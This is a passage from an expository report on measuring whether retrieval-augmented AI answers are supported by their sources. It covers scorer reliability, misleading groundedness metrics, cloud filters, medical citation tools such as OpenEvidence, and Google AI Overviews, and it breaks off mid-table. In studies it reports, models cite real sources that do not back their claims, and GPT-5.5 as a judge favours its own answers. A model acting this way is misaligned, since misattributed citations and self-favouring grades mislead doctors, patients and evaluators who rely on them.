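Ding and colleagues, whose decoy test showed how shared words can mislead a scorer, also asked whether a scorer that works on one dataset will work on another. They tested eight lightweight scorers against human labels and measured each by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen supported claim higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

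| Scorer | Short factual answers (AttributedQA) | Long explanations (LFQA) | Long answers with short quotations (HAGRID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| MiniCheck, trained to check claims against documents | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight scorers on the short answers but close to guessing on the long explanations. It was also the best on HAGRID, which has long answers, so answer length cannot fully explain the drop. Long evidence may explain it, but the researchers could not isolate the cause. They also could not find a safe rule for choosing a scorer in advance. When they picked the scorer with the best average on three datasets and used it on a fourth, it fell short of the best available scorer by 0.17 on average.

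Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, never collapsed in this way as a judge. Its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.92 across four datasets, though it returned no usable score for 15% of the items. An operator with a handbook and real questions from staff should expect a good modern judge to be useful, but can't know how useful without labelling some of its own system's answers.

### When the human label is wrong

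The human labels used as the truth in these comparisons are sometimes wrong. After two rounds of training, Chen and colleagues' annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed, so the team collected up to six labels per sentence.

Human mistakes also turned up at TREC, a long-running programme in which research teams submit search systems to be evaluated in the same way. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on citations from 45 submissions covering 36 topics. The judges and GPT-4o disagreed mainly about partial support, where a passage backs some of a sentence but not all of it. Some judges had also read carelessly and marked "no support" where the passage supported the whole sentence. Another person and another model, Llama 3.1, then judged the disputed cases, and both agreed with GPT-4o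 more often than with the original human judge.

The second person's verdict supports GPT-4o more strongly than Llama's verdict does, because models can share the same mistakes. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 items independently. The two models agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83) but only moderately with people (about 0.47). They matched the human labels on 93% and 88% of short factual answers, but on only 58% and 63% of answers to experts' questions. Human error may explain some of that gap. But when an operator checks one model's verdicts with a second model, their agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

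Chen and colleagues found that testing a judge against another judge's labels can overstate its accuracy. They gave their judge three worked examples, and the new version was 93% accurate against the original judge's labels but 74% accurate against human labels.

How a judge treats partial support also affects published results. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports citation scores for 17 topics in the following year's track, assigned entirely by an open model, GPT-OSS 120B. The top system scored 95%. A judge that was stricter about partially supported sentences could score the same system noticeably lower.

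### How a system with no documents scored 0.978

A score can also mislead because of what it counts, even if every verdict is right. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared five ways of searching 40,181 passages from medical research. GPT-4o-mini answered the same 250 questions with each method, then judged the answers using DeepEval, a widely used evaluation tool. As a baseline, they also ran the system without documents.

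| System | Groundedness (DeepEval's "faithfulness") | Relevance of the answer to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Five search methods | 0.893 to 0.902 | 0.658 to 0.701 |
| No documents | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The system that was given no documents got the highest groundedness score. Bal and Puhan explain that the metric checks for claims that contradict the supplied text, and this system had no text to contradict. But their description of the method defines the metric as whether the context supports every claim, and by that definition an answer that made claims without any documents should have scored zero.

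The two definitions differ in how they treat claims that the documents don't address. The handbook assistant's answer scored 80% for groundedness because no passage addressed its claim that a manager cannot refuse the leave. If the score counted every claim that no passage contradicts, the answer would get 100% despite the invented legal right.

This fault is dangerous in a live system because the score can rise when the search breaks. If the index failed overnight and the assistant began answering from memory, an operator would see the score rise from about 0.90 to 0.98. Bal and Puhan recommend reading the score together with measures of relevance and retrieval, which would have exposed the failure here. A simpler safeguard is to give no groundedness score to an answer generated without retrieved documents.

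The scores of around 0.90 for the five search methods are also uncertain, because the researchers used the same model to write and judge the answers and had no human labels. Their conclusion that the instructions reliably suppressed hallucination is therefore too strong. If unsupported additions don't count against an answer, a model can make them and still score high.

### How an incomplete log hid an improvement

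Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, reported making the opposite kind of mistake. They built a research assistant that searches a group's own collection of scientific papers, reads the promising ones in full, and searches again if necessary. They compared it, on 199 biology questions, with a simple system that searches once and gives the model the top five results. They expected more of the assistant's claims than the simple system's to be supported by what had been retrieved.

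Their judge was MiniCheck, which they had first tested on 120 labelled responses from RAGTruth. Its AUROC was 0.95 on question answering, the task they needed, but only 0.71 and 0.72 on the other two tasks. The first comparison nevertheless found a difference of only one or two percentage points between the two systems. The result was the same in three runs with two different language models, which would normally make a null result convincing.

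The fault was in the log. The software collected passages for the judge using a list of the assistant's retrieval tools, and nobody had updated the list when the developers added a search stage and a reading stage. The judge therefore never received much of what the assistant had read. If the assistant took a figure from page nine of a paper, and the log held only passages from other tools, the judge correctly marked the figure as unsupported by the passages it had.

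| Language model | Simple system | Research assistant | Difference with the full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 29.0% | 62.7% | 33.6 points |
| Qwen3.8 | 28.2% | 54.0% | 25.8 points |

With the complete log, the average share of supported claims roughly doubled. Repeating the experiment had not exposed the error because every run used the same faulty list. Any operator whose developers add a search tool without telling the people who run the evaluation could make the same mistake. Checking a few of the claims scored as unsupported by hand against what the assistant had read would probably have revealed the problem.

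Even the corrected figures are too low, because MiniCheck compares each claim with one passage at a time. The handbook claim that notice must go to Human Resources in writing needs two passages to support it, so MiniCheck would count it as unsupported. Fischer and colleagues also tested a model with no documents and, unlike Bal and Puhan, left its groundedness score blank.

### Filters sold with cloud services

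A groundedness filter uses a judge to check the model's output before it reaches the user. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sell one as part of their cloud services, but their 2025 documentation shows that the products are quite different.

| | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety | Google Vertex AI Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Source text, question and answer | Source text and answer, plus the question if there is one | Answer and up to 200 "facts" |
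| Result | One score for grounding and one for relevance | A yes-or-no verdict, the ungrounded share of the text, and the passages concerned | A support score from 0 to 1, and citations for each claim |
| Threshold | The operator sets one for each score, from 0 to 0.99 | None for the operator to set | The operator sets how strong a citation must be (0.6 by default) |
| Action | Blocks answers below either threshold | Reports the problem, and can rewrite the text | Leaves the decision to the operator |
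| Maximum source text | 100,000 characters | 55,000 characters | 10,000 characters per fact |

Amazon illustrates its grounding and relevance scores with a source that gives the capitals of Britain and Japan. If a user asks for the capital of Japan, "London" is ungrounded, while "London is the capital of the UK" is grounded but irrelevant. The relevance score would have helped with Bal and Puhan's baseline. Amazon supports the check for summaries, paraphrases and single questions, but not for chatbot conversations, which is how most people use these systems. A likely difficulty is that a follow-up such as "And if I'm adopting?" makes no sense without the earlier messages.

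Google treats a claim as grounded only if the facts support all of it. If the facts name a company's founders but not the year they founded it, a sentence that gives both is ungrounded. This rule settles how to label the partly supported claims that divided the judges at TREC, but it will also flag some answers that most readers would accept.

Microsoft's filter, still a preview in 2025, has separate settings for medical and general text and can correct an answer to match its sources. This helps when the sources are right, but if the corpus still contains last year's handbook and the model's answer gives the new rule, the correction would replace a true statement with a false one.

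All three filters check whether the retrieved text supports an answer, not whether the answer is true, so they will pass an answer that faithfully copies an outdated page or omits a rule the search never found. They can also block true statements. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, criticise existing detectors for treating correct statements as hallucinations when the retrieved text doesn't support them. Their alternative estimates whether a claim is true, using different methods for supported and unsupported claims. It may suit a general assistant, but a government service that has promised to answer only from official pages has good reason to block unsupported claims, whether true or false.

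A live filter must also be fast. In tests reported in *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026), a GPT-4o judge took about 5.3 seconds per answer. Adding that to GOV.UK Chat's current average wait would lengthen it by about half. The paper's own monitor took under a thousandth of a second. It measures the distance between the model's internal state while answering and a numerical summary of the retrieved text, and flags answers beyond a set distance. On medical questions its AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.948 for GPT-4o.

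The method is fast, but it works only for operators who can read the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. The team also created its bad examples by replacing the retrieved text with contradictions, so the detection figures may be as inflated as those on HaluEval. The monitor did worse when the retrieved text was on topic but incomplete. In those cases, on questions that required several documents, its AUROC was 0.82 with Llama-2 and 0.86 with Llama-3, two of the four models tested.

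### What a warning is worth

Amazon has advertised that its guardrails filter out over 75% of hallucinated responses in RAG and summarisation. An operator can't tell from this figure how many good answers the filter would also block, or how often a flag would be right, which depends on how common bad answers are.

Suppose 5% of a system's 10,000 answers are ungrounded, and a filter catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the grounded answers. That false-alarm rate is slightly lower than FaithJudge's.

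| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded answers | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Good answers | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| **Total** | **1,350** | **8,650** | **10,000** |

Only 400 of the 1,350 flags, or about 30%, are correct. Good answers are so much more common than bad ones that wrongly flagging a tenth of them produces most of the flags. The filter is still useful because it cuts the ungrounded share of the answers that reach users from 5% to about 1.2% (100 of 8,650). However, it also keeps 950 good answers from users.

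None of this shows in overall accuracy. The filter classifies about 89.5% of the answers correctly, while one that never flagged anything would classify about 95% correctly.

The judge in Chen and colleagues' test would do worse. In that test, 60% of its flags were right, but 35% of the answers were bad. If it kept the same error rates in a system where 5% were bad, it would raise about 3,200 flags, and only 13% would be right. Better models make this problem worse. If the share of ungrounded answers fell from 5% to 1%, the filter in the table would raise 1,070 flags, and 80 would be right. Reviewers would then have good reason to start ignoring its warnings.

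### Moving the threshold

An operator can usually make a filter stricter or more lenient by changing its threshold. A stricter setting catches more ungrounded answers and blocks more good ones, so the right choice depends on what each mistake costs. Let a wrongly blocked answer cost 1 unit, perhaps because the employee has to email Human Resources instead, and let a missed error cost *m* units. Then:

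Total cost = *m* × missed errors + good answers blocked

The table applies this to three invented settings of one filter, again with 500 ungrounded answers in 10,000. The middle row is the filter from the example above.

| Setting | Errors missed | Good answers blocked | Flags that are right | Cost if *m* = 2 | Cost if *m* = 10 | Cost if *m* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 50%, wrongly flags 2% | 250 | 190 | 57% | **690** | 2,690 | 25,190 |
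| Middle: catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 100 | 950 | 30% | 1,150 | **1,950** | 10,950 |
| Strict: catches 95%, wrongly flags 30% | 25 | 2,850 | 14% | 2,900 | 3,100 | **5,350** |

The lenient setting gives the smallest total loss when a missed error counts as less than about 5 units, which might be true of questions about parking. The middle setting is best between about 5 and 25 units, and the strict setting is best above that. If a miss counts as more than 266 units, even the strict setting gives a larger loss than blocking every answer (9,500 units). A system with this filter should not answer such questions unless a person checks each reply.

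If people review the flagged answers, good answers that were wrongly flagged are delayed rather than lost. At two minutes per answer, review would take 45 hours at the middle setting and about 111 at the strict one. The extra 66 hours would catch 75 more errors, or one for every 53 minutes of work. That much work is justified for drug doses but hard to justify for a staff handbook.

Developers often choose a threshold without considering how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm. Yu and colleagues used Youden's J, a common statistical rule that picks the setting with the largest gap between the share of bad answers caught and the share of good answers flagged. Here it would pick the middle setting (80% − 10% = 70 points). When half the answers are bad, as in their main test, using this rule amounts to treating a miss and a false alarm as equally serious. When only 5% are bad, it amounts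 to treating a miss as 19 times as serious (95 ÷ 5), which may not match the operator's view.

Blocking an answer is worthwhile when its chance of being ungrounded exceeds 1/(*m* + 1), which is 9% if *m* is 10 and 1% if *m* is 100. The same calculation determines when a system should abstain. An operator could apply this threshold directly if a filter's score were a true probability, but a groundedness score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean a 70% chance that the answer is grounded, and the same score may mean something different in another company's product. The operator has to find out what the scores mean by having people label real answers at several scores.

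This takes more labels than most operators expect. A random sample of 200 answers would contain about ten ungrounded ones. If the filter caught eight of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Finding 100 ungrounded answers would mean labelling about 2,000. Ideally, more than one person would label each answer, given how often Chen and colleagues' trained annotators were wrong. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that the operator should also repeat the measurement when the documents or the kinds of questions change.

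## Medical answer tools and their references

A doctor who checks a drug dose with an AI tool needs a source she can trust, because a mistake may harm a patient before anyone notices it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, gives three criteria for a source. It should exist, support the specific claim, and suit the reader's situation and intended action. Researchers have good evidence that the best-known medical tool cites real sources. Their evidence on whether sources support the claims comes mostly from older models, and they know very little about whether the sources suit the patient.

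### How SourceCheckup tests a medical reference

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced SourceCheckup, an automated test of whether cited web pages support medical answers, in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Running it on seven models with 800 questions produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Their 2024 preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, describes an earlier run with 1,200 questions and five models. The details below come from that earlier run.

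The team had GPT-4 write new questions, each from a web page, because models may have memorised the answers to published exam questions. They took 400 pages from each of three sources: the Mayo Clinic, which writes for patients; UpToDate, a reference work for doctors; and r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Each model then gave a short answer with a list of sources, and GPT-4 split the answer into separate statements.

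Software downloaded the cited pages, and GPT-4 compared every statement with every page. A statement passed if at least one page supported it, even if the answer cited that page for a different sentence. Like MiniCheck, this method fails a statement that only two pages combined would support.

The team checked each automated step against doctors' judgments. One doctor found that all 100 sampled questions made sense and matched their source pages. In another sample, all 330 statements GPT-4 extracted came from the original answers, though it missed six others. Three doctors then judged 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict on 88.0% of pairs, while any two doctors agreed with each other on 85.2% on average. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because a majority verdict is less variable than one doctor's opinion. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors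 on 81% to 88% of pairs, about as often as the doctors agreed with each other.

| Model in the preprint | Links that opened | Statements with support | Answers with every statement supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Web search almost eliminated dead and invented links, but about three in ten statements were still unsupported. Doctors reviewed 110 statements from GPT-4 with web search that the judge had rejected, and agreed that 105 were unsupported. This shows that few of the judge's rejections were wrong, but not how many unsupported statements it accepted.

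Some of the failures were missing references rather than bad ones. GPT-4 with web search gave no sources in over a fifth of its answers, despite being told to include them. Among the answers that did have sources, roughly two-thirds had support for every statement (54% ÷ 0.8). The published version tested GPT-4o with web search and found similar results. About 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

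All these models are now obsolete, so their scores should not be applied to the tools doctors use in late 2026. The examples still show how a working link can mislead. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an answer that cited a source for the claim that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, although the source's conclusion was the opposite. Another answer recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, whose current runs one way, but the cited source covered only biphasic machines, whose current runs both ways. The dose may have been right, since 360 joules was long the usual setting for monophasic machines, but a doctor could not have confirmed it from that page.

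When GPT-4 used web search, its references fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% of its answers to questions based on Reddit posts. The Reddit questions were more open-ended and often needed several sources. They are also closest to what a worried patient would type, so patients, who are least able to judge an answer, were getting the weakest references.

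### The references in OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is a RAG tool that answers doctors' questions from medical literature and other clinical sources. The company says over 40% of US physicians, or about 400,000 people, consult it daily.

For *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (2026), Lotan, Omar and colleagues gave OpenEvidence 150 standardised prompts and examined all 4,979 references it returned. They confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in only three abstracts. Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals. The general models in the 2024 preprint did far worse without web search, with between 31% and 59% of their links failing.

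But Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims, so their result backs only the same narrow kind of promise that LexisNexis made about its linked legal citations. An audit of whether references exist would not have caught an error that GPT-4o made in a separate experiment described below. GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a real study of how the body processes the drug, but that study had used a 400 mg dose without looking at safety.

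The number of references also makes checking hard. OpenEvidence returned an average of 33 per prompt. A doctor who spent two minutes on each would need more than an hour to check one answer.

*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, covers 11 evaluations published up to January 2026. It likewise reports that the tool avoided fabricated citations but sometimes misinterpreted sources it had cited accurately. The tool did best where a guideline settled the question and was less consistent on complex cases. It tended to reinforce doctors' decisions rather than change them, which could mean that the doctors were already right or that the tool too readily supplied evidence for what they already believed.

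### Good references and wrong decisions

Doctors also use these tools to help decide what to do. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined decisions about how urgently a patient needs care. It reused a test that other researchers had given to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for the public. Clinicians had written 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and one that added objective clinical data. Each of these 60 versions was presented with 16 combinations of patient demographics and context, for a total of 960 prompts. Half the prompts described clear cases and half described borderline ones.

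OpenEvidence chose the right level of urgency in 71.3% of the 449 clear cases for which it made a recommendation. If the other 31 clear cases count as failures, the figure is about 67%.

| Error | OpenEvidence | ChatGPT Health (earlier study) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated an emergency as less urgent | 12.5% | 51.6% |
| Sent a patient who could stay at home for care | 68.0% | 64.8% |

OpenEvidence's errors depended heavily on the patient information it had. With symptoms alone, it underrated 25% of emergencies and overrated 78.7% of home cases. With objective data, it underrated no emergencies and overrated 57.8% of home cases. Retrieval from medical papers cannot supply a particular patient's test results. GOV.UK Chat similarly lacked information about the pensioner's other income.

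In 65 of the 960 cases, OpenEvidence responded with a request for more evidence instead of a level of urgency. All 65 were symptom-only cases in which the patient needed routine care or none at all. It assigned a level of urgency in every symptom-only emergency, where its most dangerous mistakes occurred.

Jia and colleagues also added remarks that might sway the tool's decisions and found no clear effect, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. The 960 prompts covered only 30 scenarios, so a few difficult scenarios could account for many of the errors. The researchers did not score the references in this test, so it cannot show whether better-supported answers led to better decisions. It does show that a tool with almost no fabricated references can still get a decision wrong.

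### Two studies with opposite winners

In June 2026 two studies compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose models and reached opposite conclusions. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published one of them in *Nature Medicine*. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that in that study GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed both OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a rival tool built on the UpToDate reference work. The other study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used a set of questions called Real-POCQi and found that doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

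| | *Nature Medicine* study | Real-POCQi study |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 exam questions, 500 clinical scenarios and 100 real questions from an organisation's ChatGPT service | 620 real questions from OpenEvidence and 187 clinical scenarios |
| Graders | Three AI models for the benchmarks; 12 doctors for the real questions, three per answer | 149 doctors from 36 states, matched to questions by specialty |
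| Method for real questions | Scored each answer separately | Compared two answers side by side |
| Criteria for real questions | Correctness, clarity, completeness and safety | Accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness |
| Highest rated | General models | OpenEvidence |

The exam questions came from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The scenarios in both studies came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with marking criteria written by doctors.

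An earlier preprint by the *Nature Medicine* researchers, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025), tested older models and did not use doctors as graders. On MedQA, GPT-5 scored 96.2%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The gap was wider on HealthBench, where GPT-5 scored 97.0%, OpenEvidence 74.3% and UpToDate 75.2%. As a group, the general models did significantly better than the clinical tools on completeness, communication and awareness of context, but the preprint does not report such a lead on accuracy.

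The preprint lists funding from the US National Cancer Institute, the W.M. Keck Foundation and the South Korean government. It also discloses that Oermann consulted for Google, which makes Gemini, and owned shares in three other companies.

OpenEvidence demanded that the paper be retracted. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* describes the company's public attack on it, and Spichak sets out the main charges. One was that the general models had probably seen the benchmark questions and answers in training. The journal's reviewers had raised the same concern, so the researchers added the 100 real questions. The objection is fair for the benchmarks but much weaker for the new questions. It is also awkward for OpenEvidence, which had advertised a perfect score on licensing exam questions. In September 2026 the company announced that its Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA, according to Bruce (2026),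 in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. It released three new models for clinicians at the same time, so both studies may already describe an outdated product.

OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its software to power a competing medical AI, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Oermann replied that he and his colleagues stood by the results and had disclosed their interests as the rules required. UpToDate made the more useful criticism that nobody can reproduce the results on the real questions, because the researchers published only a sample of those questions.

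Real-POCQi has the opposite conflict of interest. OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors. None of the researchers worked for the company. They fixed their statistical plan in advance, analysed the results without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings. These precautions reduce bias in the analysis more than in the choice of questions and graders. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, but only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation, and about half of those had accounts with the company.

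### What the doctors' ratings measured

Feng and colleagues scored each system by its "win difference":

Win difference = (comparisons won − comparisons lost) / all comparisons

In the main analysis, OpenEvidence scored 24.7% for accuracy, Claude −1.5%, Gemini −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%. For comparison, a system that wins half of its comparisons, loses a quarter and ties the rest scores 25%. Many comparisons were ties. Doctors comparing OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 rated OpenEvidence more accurate in 45.0% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and saw no difference in the remaining 40%.

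The study is unusual in asking doctors about sources. But its main analysis used ratings from the two-thirds of doctors who saw the answers without citations. The other third saw the answers with citations.

| Criterion | OpenEvidence's win difference, citations hidden | Citations shown |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7% | 35.7% |
| Clinical utility | 29.6% | 46.2% |
| Completeness | 30.9% | 51.6% |
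| Source quality | 38.8% | 59.3% |
| Verifiability | 26.2% | 59.7% |

The doctors in the main analysis could judge source quality only from an answer's text, for example by whether it named a guideline. Even those who saw the citations probably checked few of them, since the median time across the study for reading two answers and giving five ratings was 127 seconds. Doctors also agreed about verifiability only slightly more than they would by chance (a weighted kappa of 0.09). They rated OpenEvidence's answers as easier to verify, but did not establish that the references supported the answers.

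Feng and colleagues hid the citations because the citation style might reveal which system had written an answer. Doctors who recognised OpenEvidence might have favoured it, so some of the increase in the last column may reflect familiarity. Familiarity cannot explain the whole lead, since doctors without an account also rated OpenEvidence ahead on accuracy, by 22.6% compared with 33.8% among account holders. Answer length cannot explain the whole lead either, because although GPT-5.5 was at a disadvantage from writing the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, OpenEvidence had a positive accuracy score even when its own answer was shorter.

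### How the choice of questions and criteria can reverse a ranking

Doctors may use different tools for different kinds of questions. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for "a simple evidence lookup, like a drug dose" and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. If others do the same, a sample of questions from OpenEvidence will contain many lookups, while one from ChatGPT will have more open-ended problems.

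Suppose a specialised tool gives the better answer to 70% of lookups and 30% of difficult cases. In a sample with 80% lookups, it wins 62% of comparisons (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%). If only 20% are lookups, it wins 38%. Honest researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same two tools if their samples contained different mixes of questions.

Real-POCQi does contain many lookup questions, such as what size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a mass. An earlier comparison, *Battle of the Bots*, also suggests that OpenEvidence is strong when the answer is in a guideline. OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot scored highest of 15 tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. When asked about a risk factor for infection after a fracture, most tools chose a familiar condition such as diabetes, but the guideline named smoking. A model that relies on general medical knowledge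 can easily make that mistake.

The type of question cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because both groups used HealthBench. OpenEvidence scored below every general model on it in the preprint, but led on all five criteria when Feng and colleagues' doctors compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions. Its 14.1% lead on accuracy was smaller than its lead on questions from its own users, so the source of the questions probably had some effect. The rest of the conflict must come from other differences, including newer versions of the tools, a different selection of HealthBench questions, and how the answers were marked.

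HealthBench's criteria reward, among other things, communication suited to the reader's expertise. A terse answer written for a specialist may lose points for omitting details the specialist doesn't need. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that broad ratings also favour general models because those models are more fluent and conversational. Adding criteria about sources helps a tool designed around references, but this can't explain OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy in Real-POCQi.

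Automatic judges are another source of disagreement. GPT-4.1 graded the preprint's answers, so OpenAI had made the judge, one of the benchmarks and the winning model. When Feng and colleagues had three general models repeat the doctors' comparisons, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and the three models' combined verdict had almost no correlation with the doctors' ranking (−0.07 on average). This is a reason to distrust the preprint's ranking on HealthBench, but not the later results on the 100 real questions, which doctors graded.

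Neither group checked claims against the cited documents, which SourceCheckup does. Feng and colleagues released their data, so other researchers could now run that check on questions doctors asked. Ghassemi considers the evidence insufficient to say that these tools improve patients' health.

### Whether retrieval itself improves the answers

Neither result isolates the effect of retrieval. OpenEvidence differs from the general models in its underlying model, instructions, documents and style of answer, as well as its search. In Real-POCQi, the general models could search the web, so doctors were comparing systems that could all retrieve documents. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that poor retrieval may have limited the specialised tools' performance, but they couldn't inspect how those tools worked.

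To isolate the effect of retrieval, researchers have to run the same model with and without it. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and the small model Llama-3.1-8B. They used 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the licensing exam. Each question had a list of facts that a good answer must contain. Eighteen medical experts then judged the retrieved passages, the citations and the answers.

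The search returned 16 passages per question, but only 21.8% of them contained a required fact, and for 31% of questions none did. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of that material in its answer. With retrieval, the share of factually correct answers fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama.

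Retrieval also changed what the models left out. When the search found a required fact and the model cited the passage, GPT-4o included that fact 66.8% of the time, compared with 63.7% without retrieval. When the search missed the fact, Llama included it only 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% without retrieval. The models seem to have dropped correct information they would otherwise have supplied from memory. A strictly grounded system is supposed to leave out facts it didn't retrieve, but in medicine the missing fact might be a reason not to give a drug.

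Kim and colleagues then improved the search in two ways. A model used its reasoning about the case to write a better query, and a filter trained on the experts' labels removed irrelevant passages. They tested the improved search on 1,278 clinical cases published in the journal *JAMA*. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval.

| Model | Ordinary retrieval | Improved retrieval |
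|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Better retrieval helped the weaker models most. GPT-5.4 had probably learned most of the documents' content in training, so relevant passages added little and irrelevant ones could make its answers worse. Even the improved search had faults. In one child's case, the model first guessed parvovirus, so the system searched for evidence of parvovirus and missed the correct diagnosis, the tick-borne disease ehrlichiosis. In a sample of the *JAMA* cases, experts judged 36.3% of the passages cited by Llama-3.1-8B to be irrelevant. That weakens the case for keeping retrieval only so that doctors can review the basis of a recommendation, as US regulatory guidance calls for with some software.

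These results do not show that retrieval makes OpenEvidence worse, since its search may be much better than the one Kim and colleagues built. Their tests also drew on established knowledge, which favours models answering from memory. Retrieval should help most with a guideline that changed last month, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's records, and Kim and colleagues note that benchmarks rarely include such material. A fair test of OpenEvidence would run its model on such questions with and without search, which none of these studies did.

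## AI search and news answers drawn from the open web

City officials, legal publishers and medical companies choose the documents that their tools search, but nobody approves the sources when an AI tool searches the open web. A search engine ranks whatever pages it has indexed, including newspapers, shop listings, satire and Facebook posts, and the model writes its answer from some of them.

The most widely seen tool of this kind is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary search results. Google's Gemini model writes them and links to web pages as sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's figure of more than 2 billion users and points out that many may not realise a machine wrote the answer.

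### How Oumi tested AI Overviews

The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews in late 2025 and early 2026 at the request of the New York Times. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method. Oumi used SimpleQA, an OpenAI collection of over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. Software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview, converted it to text and downloaded the cited pages. Many of Google's links lead to a specific passage on a page. Oumi assessed only the overviews whose links were all of this kind and whose passages the software could find, which left 1,609 in the second round.

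Two automatic judges then scored each overview. GPT-5 compared only the answer to the question with the known answer, while Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim in the overview. GPT-5 would therefore count an overview as correct if it gave the right year for a museum's opening but named the wrong architect.

Of the 1,609 overviews, 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. The cited passages supported 67% of the 4,876 claims. A legal answer with 18 claims can lack full support mainly because it is long, but the overviews averaged only three claims each, so length is not the main reason so few were fully supported.

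The New York Times article, which the Miami Herald republished as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, gives examples of the errors. When asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook page where Marley's daughter had posted photographs with no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. A reader could have opened all three and still not known the answer. In another case, the overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame. It linked to the organization's website, which listed him as a member, so a reader could easily have caught the mistake.

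Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited of the 5,380 sources. But Google cited Facebook only slightly more often in wrong answers (7%) than in right ones (5%), so its use of Facebook explains few of the errors.

### More correct answers, fewer supported ones

Between the two rounds, Google switched the model behind the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Oumi obtained usable overviews and citations in both rounds for only 158 questions, and these allow a direct comparison.

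| Share of all 158 overviews | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
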